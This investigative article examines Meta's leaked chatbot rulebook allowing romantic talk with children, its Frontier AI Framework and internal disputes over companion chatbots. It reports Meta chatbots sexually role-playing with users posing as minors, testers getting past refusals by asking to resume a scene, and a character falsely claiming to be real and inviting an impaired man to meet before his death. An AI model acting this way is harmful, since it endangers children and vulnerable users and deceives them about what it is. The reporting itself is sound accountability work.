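# Meta's chatbot rules on minors and the scope of its Frontier AI Framework

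## What are Meta's chatbot content rules and its Frontier AI Framework?

In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had two written policies on artificial intelligence (AI). An internal rulebook of more than 200 pages set out what its chatbots were allowed to produce. A public framework described how the company would keep its most advanced models from contributing to a catastrophe. The rulebook allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, a subject the framework did not cover.

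The rulebook, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", became public on 14 August 2025, when Reuters described a copy in an article that Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. They covered much more than children. For instance, they barred Meta's assistant from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice, and let it write a false story about a living person as long as it labelled the story untrue.

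### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta AI is the company's general chatbot assistant, which answers questions and makes pictures inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and a separate Meta AI app. The same apps also have chatbots with a name and a personality, called AI characters or AI personas. Meta made some of these itself, such as "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach". Users made others with AI Studio, a tool launched in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024). They chose a character's name, personality, tone, picture and tagline, and could keep it private, share it with friends or open it to anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta showcased mild examples: a chef's tips on eating like a local, a dog that gives affirmations and a talking stress ball. Instagram creators could also set up a character to answer fans' messages for them.

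A character of this kind doesn't need its own model. AI Studio ran on Llama 3.1, which was then Meta's latest language model, and the maker's choices served as instructions to it. So whatever Meta trained the model to do, or failed to train it to do, could show up in any character. Meta closed the creation tool in August 2026 but left existing characters running.

Meta's main apps admit users from the age of 13, and for a time those users could chat with both the assistant and characters. *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, describes the chatbots before Meta restricted this access. On Instagram, they appeared among real people's accounts in the place where users send direct messages. Teenagers did not need to download anything, and parents could not monitor or block the conversations. In messages to testers using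 teen accounts, characters posed as real people with families and a school, and one claimed to have seen the tester in the hallway.

Companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, existed before Meta's. To use Replika or Character.AI, the best-known examples, a person has to find the product and register for an account. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the Reuters reporter behind the story, contrasts this with Meta's companions, which are already in the user's inbox. Unlike a teenager who signs up to Replika, one who opens Instagram to message a friend can come across a companion without looking for it.

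Meta has since treated the assistant and the characters differently. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised parents a switch to turn off one-on-one chats with characters while the assistant stayed available. (Adam Mosseri runs Instagram and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer.) In January 2026 the company announced a pause on teens' access to characters worldwide, but kept the assistant. Teens still use the assistant, and *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a default "13+" setting for them in the separate app. The Content Risk Standards covered both the assistant and the characters, so the rules remained relevant to teens after the pause. Common Sense Media had rated the product unacceptably risky for teens in both modes.

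### How a content standard shapes a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then narrow its behaviour by training it further on human judgements of its answers. Those judgements are only useful if the people making them are roughly consistent with one another, so a content standard gives them shared criteria. Horwitz described Meta's standard as a reference for internal staff and for the contract workers who train its models.

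Policy staff begin by writing a prompt that a user might enter, then sort possible answers into acceptable and unacceptable, sometimes with a reason. One entry in the Content Risk Standards covered requests for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands. The document showed such a picture, marked unacceptable, beside an acceptable one of Swift clutching a very large fish, which the chatbot could produce to deflect the request. For the prompt "kids fighting", an image of a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable, but an image of one small girl impaling another was not. With only a general rule against violent images of children, graders would have to guess whether the punch was allowed. The passages on romantic conversation with children also paired a sample prompt with a sample answer.

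Meta hires contract workers through outside platforms. Smith (2025), writing in *Fortune* and drawing on interviews by Business Insider, named two of these platforms, Alignerr and Outlier (owned by the data company Scale AI). The workers review people's actual exchanges with Meta's chatbots and grade each answer against the standard. They reported seeing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

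Developers then use the marks to train the chatbot, commonly in one or both of two ways. They can collect answers that graders approved and train the chatbot to imitate them. They can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the mark a grader would give, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. With either method, the chatbot does not need to consult the rulebook during a conversation. Training makes the kinds of answers that graders marked down rarer, while answers that graders let through can stay about as likely as before.

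Filters are the last layer and run while the chatbot is in use. Separate software checks the user's message or the chatbot's draft answer, and can block it or replace it with something else, such as crisis line details. Common Sense Media's testers found that Meta's system had become much better at catching sexual content on teen accounts after earlier fixes, though explicit roleplay still sometimes got through. The system also missed a description of a teacher grooming a pupil, apparently because the message contained none of the explicit words that usually trigger a filter. Outside testers cannot tell whether a failure came from training or filtering, but their results do show that a filter is a poor substitute for a model that avoids the answer in the first place.

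According to the document, the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. Horwitz explained that "acceptable" meant Meta would not change the model merely because it had given that answer. Meta's staff had approved letting trainers leave romantic lines to children uncorrected, but nobody was instructing the chatbots to produce them.

How reassuring that is depends on how the chatbots behaved without correction. According to Horwitz, Meta's companions flirted readily, and it was hard to keep a conversation from becoming flirtatious without objecting. If so, deciding not to correct the chatbots largely meant deciding to let them flirt. Meta denies that the passages on children ever represented its policy, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

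Until the leak, users and parents could not know what the rules allowed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such rulebooks are some of the best documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

### What a frontier safety framework is

Meta's other policy is a frontier safety framework, a type of document that AI companies do publish. It sets out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. The dangers these policies most often cover are help with making biological weapons,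 help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Most of the policies include conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

Companies' frameworks cover different risks, however, and need not be limited to weapons and hacking. Meta's 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer, listed child sexual exploitation among the malicious uses in its framework, and the chipmaker NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination at scale.

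Meta wrote its framework to keep a promise it made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It was one of 16 companies that agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

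The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, but they do not define "severe". Companies were to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but in practice each company decided which harms to count. The commitments were also voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

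Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. Its logic is easiest to follow through one of its own cases:

- **Outcome.** Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome that it wants to prevent. In this case an AI system breaks into a large company's well-defended computer network with no human doing any of the steps.
- **Threat scenario.** Meta then describes a path to that outcome. An attacker has the model get into the network, find sensitive data, move from machine to machine and steal the data or hold it to ransom, far faster or more cheaply than hired criminals could.
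- **Evaluation.** Staff work out which abilities the model would need, such as solving hard hacking challenges at the level of a professional, and test for them. If the model has them all, further tests examine whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning roughly that the attacker could not manage without it.
- **Threshold.** The results place the model at one of three levels. At moderate risk it gives no significant help towards any scenario. At high risk it gives significant help without making a scenario possible. At critical risk it would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that in the setting where it plans to use the model.
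- **Measure.** Each level has a consequence. Meta may release a moderate-risk model. It holds back a high-risk one, limits access to a core research team and works to reduce the risk. At the critical level it stops development.

The levels depend on experts' judgement of how much extra help a model would give an attacker. Meta conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to measure this in definitive numbers. Senior decision-makers approve the experts' judgement, and a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release.

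This procedure covers only models and the decision to develop or release them. It does not consider a chatbot's tone with a 14-year-old at any stage, and such a risk was unlikely to qualify, because Meta included only risks that met four criteria, one of which was catastrophic scale. Meta described the framework as "one component of our wider AI governance program" and wrote that it did not reflect the full spectrum of risks that Meta assesses. The framework's omission of children is therefore not evidence that Meta lacked a process for them; the Content Risk Standards were part of one.

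In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The table compares the chatbot rules and the original framework as they stood in mid-2025, before the leak.

| | Content Risk Standards | Frontier AI Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Text and images that Meta AI and AI characters produce | Cyber, chemical and biological catastrophe |
| Audience | Meta staff and contractors who build and train the chatbots | Governments, outside experts and the public, as well as Meta's own teams |
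| Publicity | Confidential until Reuters reported on it | Published by Meta in February 2025 |
| Approver | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the rules | A leadership team, which the framework does not name, approves each release |
| Decision it controls | Whether trainers correct a given kind of answer | Whether Meta continues to develop a model, and whether it releases it |

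## What did the leaked rules allow chatbots to say to children?

Jeff Horwitz reported on the leaked rules in two articles. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) covers the whole rulebook, and a companion article is about a retired chef who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both with the other work that won the two reporters the 2026 prize for beat reporting.

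### Permissions and limits

The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness". Chatbots could not describe sexual acts to a child during role-play, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids*. The rules also prohibited describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable.

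In one of the document's sample prompts, a user who says they are still in high school addresses the chatbot as a lover and asks what they will do that night. The answer the document labels acceptable describes physical intimacy in the language of romantic fiction, without naming a sexual act. In another, a user who says they are eight partly undresses and asks what the chatbot thinks of them. The answer labeled acceptable lavishly praises the child's body.

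The document explained its sample answer to the eight-year-old with a general rule, which Horwitz told Hendrix was that a chatbot may describe a child's attractiveness. The rule matters more than the sample because graders can apply it to messages the document never mentions. Someone grading a reply to a ten-year-old would know to pass a compliment on the child's looks and to fail one that expressed desire.

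The rules therefore still allowed romantic talk with children under 13, since the admiring answer to an eight-year-old was acceptable. For children under 13, they only limited how a chatbot could talk about a child's body. The sample that Meta rejected differed only slightly from the acceptable one, by adding an invitation to touch. Reuters quoted no such limit for teens, so the only reported restriction on romantic role-play with a 14-year-old was the ban on describing sexual acts.

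It is odd that the rules discussed eight-year-olds, since Meta's main apps do not admit children under 13. Markey (2025), a US senator, pointed this out in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The drafters may have expected some children to lie about their age when they signed up. If so, Meta could have had the chatbot end the conversation or flag the account when a user claimed to be eight. Markey asked whether its chatbots did either. The answer that the rulebook listed as acceptable did neither and continued the scene.

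### The same method on other subjects

The rules on children, like those on every other sensitive subject in the reported parts of the document, allowed a milder version of what the user wanted and prohibited a more extreme one.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a minor | Romantic or sensual conversation | Describing sexual acts during role-play |
| A child's appearance | Praise of the child's attractiveness | For a child under 13, language suggesting sexual desirability |
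| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Statements that "dehumanize people" |
| Living public figures | A false story that a British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a note that it is untrue | The same story without the note |
| Violent images | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw; an elderly person being punched or kicked | The chainsaw attack itself; death or gore |

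Limiting severity is a reasonable way to handle violent images. Many legitimate images show a fight but few need to show a disembowelling, so the rules have to set a limit somewhere between the two. This approach works badly when even the mild version is harmful, because a limit on how romantic a chatbot may be with a child still allows some romance.

Meta's rules judged romantic conversation with children by degree, although the drafters could have banned it outright, as they did with some other categories of content. For example, the rules told graders to reject two kinds of sexualised picture of Taylor Swift, even with a disclaimer.

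The rules also allowed a chatbot to tell a user that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document described this answer as wrong but allowed it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A similar gap in the rules cannot explain the entries on children, which rested on a sentence that granted permission.

### Producing speech and hosting it

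Evelyn Douek, who studies content moderation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling content is in a different position from one that produces it. She said the law was not yet settled, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". Douek was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of the material in the rules, such as the passage on race.

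If the distinction is sound, one would expect a company to be stricter with its own chatbots than with its users. Meta was stricter with its chatbots on some subjects. For example, Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to make. But Meta was more lenient with its chatbots when it came to conversations with children. Horwitz had no doubt that Meta would forbid an adult user to talk to a child on its platforms in ways the standards allowed a chatbot to.

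Hendrix noted that some civil society groups think restricting a chatbot's output may infringe a user's right to receive information, and regard that output as partly the expression of the people who design and prompt it. This is a serious objection when an adult asks for a lurid story, but it is much weaker for the sample exchange with the eight-year-old, where the child asks a question and all the admiring language comes from Meta's model.

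### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Horwitz had documented the chatbots' behaviour before he published the rules. *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which he wrote for his previous employer, The Wall Street Journal, appeared on 26 April. The Journal had held hundreds of test conversations over several months from January, with both Meta AI and characters made by users. Testers posed as people of different ages. Some used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, some stated an age during the chat, and others posed as adults talking to characters that presented themselves as minors.

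Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with the 13-year-olds' accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or moved the story to something tamer, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. Its replies worked the user's age into the story, for example by including plans to hide the meetings from parents.

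Meta had licensed the voices of several celebrities and, according to people familiar with the deals, had assured them that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. But Meta AI, using the voice of the wrestler John Cena, continued into a graphic scene with a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. In another chat, a tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on Cena after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan, and the chatbot narrated Cena's arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career. The model could evidently generate text identifying such conduct as a crime, but its training had not made it refuse to act the conduct out.

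User-made characters were no more restrained. The Journal reviewed ones that Meta had approved and recommended as "popular" and found that the vast majority would enter sexual scenarios with adults. One presented itself as a 12-year-old boy and promised not to tell its parents about dating an adult man.

Much of this went further than the leaked rules allowed. If the document already banned describing sexual acts to a child in early 2025, the explicit conversations broke Meta's own standard because of failures in training and filtering. The standard allowed the romantic build-up to them, including the sunset walks and kisses, so full compliance would not have prevented that part.

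After seeing the Journal's findings, Meta set roughly the same limit in a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. But in tests in the days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed sexual fantasies with users who merely stated that they were underage.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". The company had a point about frequency, because testers who go looking for a failure can show that it is possible, and perhaps how easy it is, but not how many teenagers encounter it.

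The complaint about hours of manipulation is less convincing. Telling a chatbot one's age is hardly manipulation, and asking it to return to an earlier scene takes one message. A Meta employee wrote internally that the AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts" even for a user who claimed to be 13. Romantic use in general was not rare either. People familiar with Meta's work told The Wall Street Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main thing users wanted from AI characters.

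### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The harm extended to adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In early 2025 he began chatting on Facebook Messenger with Meta's character "Big sis Billie". According to the transcript his family gave Horwitz, the chatbot expressed romantic feelings for him, repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him a New York address. On 25 March he hurried out to catch a train there, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. A notice at the top of the chat warned that the messages were generated by AI and that some might be inaccurate, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death.

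Horwitz acknowledged to Hendrix that the fall in the dark was partly bad luck, but the chatbot's conduct leading up to it was within the rules. Horwitz found nothing in the Content Risk Standards that restricted chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. Four months after the death, he tried Big sis Billie and other Meta characters himself. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them, and often suggested meeting in person without prompting. This is evidence, at least for adult users, against Meta's claim that only contrived conversations turn romantic.

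### Was it an error?

In Meta's first response to the leak, Andy Stone agreed that the company should never have allowed such conversations with children, but called the passages "erroneous". A spokesperson told Fox News that Meta's policies banned any content that "sexualizes children", and also banned "sexualized role play" between an adult and a minor. The spokesperson said that hundreds of examples, notes and annotations by "teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios" were separate from those policies, and that some of them were wrong.

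Parts of this are believable. The employee who complained about the chatbot's behaviour with a supposed 13-year-old wrote that it would "violate its rules", so at least some staff understood that Meta prohibited some of this behaviour. The people who approved the document, including a chief ethicist, may not have studied every example in its more than 200 pages. They are responsible for the passages they approved, but their approval doesn't show that they knew about them.

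The wording of the passages is harder to reconcile with a mistake. They included a general permission, sample answers for a high-school student and an eight-year-old, a reason for accepting one of those answers, and a limit that depended on whether the child was under 13. A careless drafter might leave one bad sample answer in a long document, but somebody had thought about where to set the limit here. Calling the passages notes on hypothetical scenarios is not much of a defense either, because Meta used hypothetical scenarios to tell its graders what to accept.

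It is also possible that the drafters saw no conflict with the policy. Meta's statement referred to content that "sexualizes" children and to "sexualized" role-play. Someone who read those words narrowly could conclude that kissing and compliments were romantic rather than sexual, and write rules that allowed romantic content and banned sexual content. The leaked limits look much like the result of such a reading. If so, the passages were a terrible interpretation of Meta's policy, but the policy was too vague to rule it out.

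Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. At least some of the inconsistency was in the instructions, not just in their enforcement, because contractors who applied the standards faithfully would have approved answers that, by Meta's account, its policies forbade.

The timing also counts against Meta. The company had seen the Journal's findings by April 2025. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg about them on 29 April, and the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) did so on 27 May. An obvious response would have been to check what the chatbot rulebook said about minors. Meta removed the passages only in August, after Reuters asked about them, so either nobody at the company had checked the rulebook before then or somebody had and left them in.

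Calling the passages "erroneous" may well fairly describe what Meta's most senior policy staff intended, but it is a weak explanation of how they were written, approved and used. Meta declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the passages. It had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults.

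### Authorship, duration and scale

In its statements that August, Meta did not identify who wrote the passages or added the examples. On 8 September Markey was still asking how the company had produced and approved the document and how examples got into it. Fox News reported that another senator, Josh Hawley, had demanded every version of the standards and a record of who decided to revise them and when. The reporting establishes that the rules ended in August 2025, but without the earlier versions it is impossible to say how long they had applied.

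The number of minors who had such conversations is also unknown. Markey cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teens had used an AI companion at least once, but that figure covers every company's products and every kind of conversation. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, which suggests that only a small share used them, though that could still be many people. Meta was better placed than anyone to estimate the number. It had told Markey in 2023 that it built its models on data from teens as well as adults, so it held at least some of the conversations needed for a count.

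## Who at Meta decided, and what did its safety staff advise?

Part of the argument inside Meta over companion chatbots became public on 26 January 2026, in a court filing by the state of New Mexico. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, had sued Meta in December 2023 over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, before the company released its companion chatbots. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) describes a hearing on 7 November 2025 at which Torrez won a dispute over including chatbot records. The trial was due in February, and Meta had objected that providing the records in the time left was "entirely infeasible".

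The filing included emails and messages that Meta employees wrote in early 2024, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes several of them. These quotes are Reuters' selection from what the state chose to file, so most of the surrounding discussion is missing. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos that the state cited.

### The messages of early 2024

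Meta's staff were arguing about whether adults should be able to create romantic characters under 18 and, separately, whether minors should be able to use romantic characters.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating and marketing a product that makes these fictional children for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating them, because "it sexualizes minors". Meta opened AI Studio to the American public about six months later, so it had time to act on the advice.

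In February an employee, whose name the filing redacts, passed on Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to interact with under-18 characters "for romance purposes", and that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teens. On the first point, Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with the objection that Sinha and Davis had raised. His reported limit for real teens was narrower. It left open whether older teens could have explicit conversations, and it did not cover romantic conversation that was not explicit.

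That is close to the limit the Content Risk Standards later set. The quoted messages don't show whether the drafters worked from Zuckerberg's direction or arrived at a similar limit on their own.

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg thought the company should frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted adults to be able to have "racier conversation on topics like sex". The state treats this as part of a decision to reject protections for children. But the quoted passages mention only adults, and they don't make clear whether the proposal he found too restrictive was about minors.

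The March dispute over parental controls is easier to interpret. One employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". According to the same exchange, colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. A wish to give adults more freedom cannot explain the refusal, because an off switch for parents would have left adults' chatbots unchanged and given parents a choice.

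Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also objected. In an email that Reuters does not date, he worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, adding that a public backlash was inevitable. Clegg's email and the March exchange are the clearest quoted objections to romantic companions for teenage users. The quoted messages from Sinha and Davis are about adults' use of fictional teenage companions, although Reuters reports that safety staff also objected more generally to building chatbots for sexual and romantic companionship.

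### How strong is the evidence about Zuckerberg?

Sinha, Davis and Clegg wrote the words attributed to them, but everything attributed to Zuckerberg comes from other people's accounts. The employee whose name is redacted relayed his views on explicit conversations and under-18 characters, and the phrase "choice and non-censorship" comes from another person's summary. The claim about his decision on parental controls passed through at least two people, because the employee was repeating what the generative AI leaders had said. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to cite the chief executive, and they may make his position sound firmer than it was.

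Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This fairly answers part of Torrez's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations, since Zuckerberg reportedly accepted their recommendations on under-18 characters. But Meta can't easily dismiss the other second-hand accounts, because Stone's own evidence is a message in which an employee relayed Zuckerberg's instructions.

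Meta said less about parental controls. A company representative told Engadget, in *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teens were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and pointed to the controls Meta had announced in October 2025. Knowing that a teenager has talked to a chatbot does not let a parent stop the conversations, and neither point addresses the claim that Zuckerberg rejected an off switch in 2024.

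Earlier press reports had described Zuckerberg as impatient with caution. Futurism, summarising The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 investigation, wrote that he had personally overseen the loosening of restrictions, chastised managers for rolling out chatbot features too slowly, and pushed for the chatbots to draw on users' profile data to keep conversations going. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people. The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI*, which carries Reuters' reporting from that August, cites two people who had worked on Meta's generative AI products. They said that in meetings in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for excessive caution over companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on their account.

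Jeff Horwitz reported both stories and may have relied on some of the same people, so the reports are less independent than they look. The meeting summary is better evidence of Zuckerberg's general attitude because somebody at Meta wrote it at the time, when no lawsuit about chatbots was expected.

### What could safety staff stop?

Safety staff might only give advice, which managers can ignore. Launch might require their sign-off, although a senior executive could overrule them. Or they might have a veto that nobody in the company can override. The quoted messages read like advice, since Davis wanted staff to "push" for a block and the employee in March had "pushed hard" for parental controls, which would have been unnecessary if they had a veto.

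According to the US public broadcaster NPR, teams of reviewers at Meta used to examine new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and product updates could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved them. The privacy reviews had legal backing because Meta has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, since 2012. That agreement covers users' personal information, so it would probably have given little support to a child safety specialist who objected to a flirtatious chatbot.

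The messages that Reuters quotes don't make clear whether the companions went through such a review in 2024 or what the reviewers concluded. The reviewers may have approved them, perhaps with conditions, or an executive may have settled the matter first. In the argument over parental controls, at least, the product group treated Zuckerberg's reported decision as final, and the employee who described it did not mention anyone staff could appeal to.

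The board of directors is above the executives. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes a committee of independent directors that meets at least quarterly and oversees privacy and product compliance. Meta lists briefings for the committee on the privacy programme, outside assessments of that programme and policy around the world. A dispute about how a chatbot should talk to teenagers could count as product compliance, but only if there was already a product rule on the matter.

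Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, has described safety staff's lack of power as a lasting feature of the company. Testifying in August 2026 in a case brought by a group of states, he said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible to deliver features" that addressed wellbeing and safety. In his view, only Zuckerberg could have changed this, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). His testimony is about social media, and his last work for Meta, as a consultant to Instagram, ended in 2021, so he cannot say from experience how the company decided about companions. The messages from 2024 do fit his description.

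New Mexico's case did not settle who had overruled whom. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains only one finding of fact about chatbots. That finding relies on an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents can misuse chatbots for sexualised interactions, and about the dangers to users under 18.

### Automated reviews

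In 2025 Meta weakened the sign-off process. Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives had complained that the reviews slowed launches.

NPR then obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met these requirements before launch. People no longer review projects by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review, for instance when a project involves a new kind of risk. The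 documents also indicated that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write down decisions in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and that software applies them to each new product. In his account, anything the software flags or the rules do not address goes to a person.

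Sherman and NPR largely agree on how the process works, including the questionnaire and the instant answer. Sherman also confirmed that the process would cover youth protection and AI governance from the start. They disagree about whether applying a rule counts as making a decision, but who can call for a human review matters more. If the software reliably sends every unfamiliar problem to an expert, as Sherman described, product teams have little opportunity to avoid scrutiny, but they have a reason not to request a review if the choice is mostly theirs, as in the slide NPR saw.

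Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, but that people would need to check it.

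There is a good case for automating some of this work. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, and many of them presumably raise the same routine questions. Michel Protti, the executive who runs the programme, described experts spending hours gathering information and completing standard forms in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", with AI usually making a first pass and experts checking its accuracy and concentrating on unfamiliar cases.

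Companion chatbots for teenagers were unfamiliar products in 2024. Meta says that when its existing requirements don't cover a new AI product, it takes critical decisions to senior experts and turns their decisions into requirements. If a decision is wrong, software that applies the requirements will repeat the mistake in every later product, faster than human reviewers would have. For example, software that checked a chatbot's answers against the Content Risk Standards before August 2025 would have passed a romantic reply to a child, while a human reviewer could have asked why the rule existed.

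Meta's leaders made the decisions about companions more than a year before the new process took effect, so automation cannot explain them. But it could make it harder for reviewers to delay a similar product now.

### Job cuts in risk and safety teams

Meta then cut the staff doing this work. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that the company had cut jobs in its risk organisation that October, two months after the rulebook leaked. Protti said that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 people and quotes Protti's memo to staff: "we don't need as many roles".

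Meta made larger cuts in May 2026. It laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and planned to change the roles of another 7,000 as it moved towards AI, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). VCPost (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that the layoffs included staff on the integrity teams, which remove harmful content and hate speech. Since the cuts affected the whole company, they are weak evidence of a decision against safety work in particular. Neither round of reports gives a figure for child safety specialists, whose advice was at issue in 2024.

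### Knowledge or authority?

Meta's leaders had plenty of warning. More than a year before The Wall Street Journal published its tests, Meta's head of child safety policy and its global head of safety had objected in writing to under-18 romantic characters. Clegg had foreseen the problem with teenagers and the public reaction. Fortune (2025), citing the Journal's investigation, noted that staff in several departments had also raised concerns that the chatbots could engage in sexual fantasy with minors.

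By the employee's account, the request to give parents a way to turn companions off failed because of who had decided against it. Meta did not need a usage forecast to grant that request. Probably nobody could have known before launch how many teenagers would use companions romantically, though better information might have strengthened the safety staff's case.

Meta failed minors who used romantic characters mainly because the staff who wanted stronger protection could only ask for it. Zuckerberg could have ordered it but reportedly said no. The accounts of his decision are second-hand, but even if the generative AI leaders misrepresented him, safety staff still lacked the power to insist.

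Zuckerberg and the safety staff did reportedly agree on banning under-18 characters for adults. Tests by The Wall Street Journal showed that adults could still find and romance such characters in early 2025. Meta can reasonably call that a failure to carry out an instruction, but it would also be expected if nobody responsible for child safety could hold back AI Studio until the ban worked.

Meta's launch review of the companions, if it carried one out, would be the best test of this explanation. If reviewers who could delay the product had examined romantic use by teens and approved it anyway, their poor judgement would explain more of the failure and a lack of authority would explain less.

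## What did Meta change after the rules became public?

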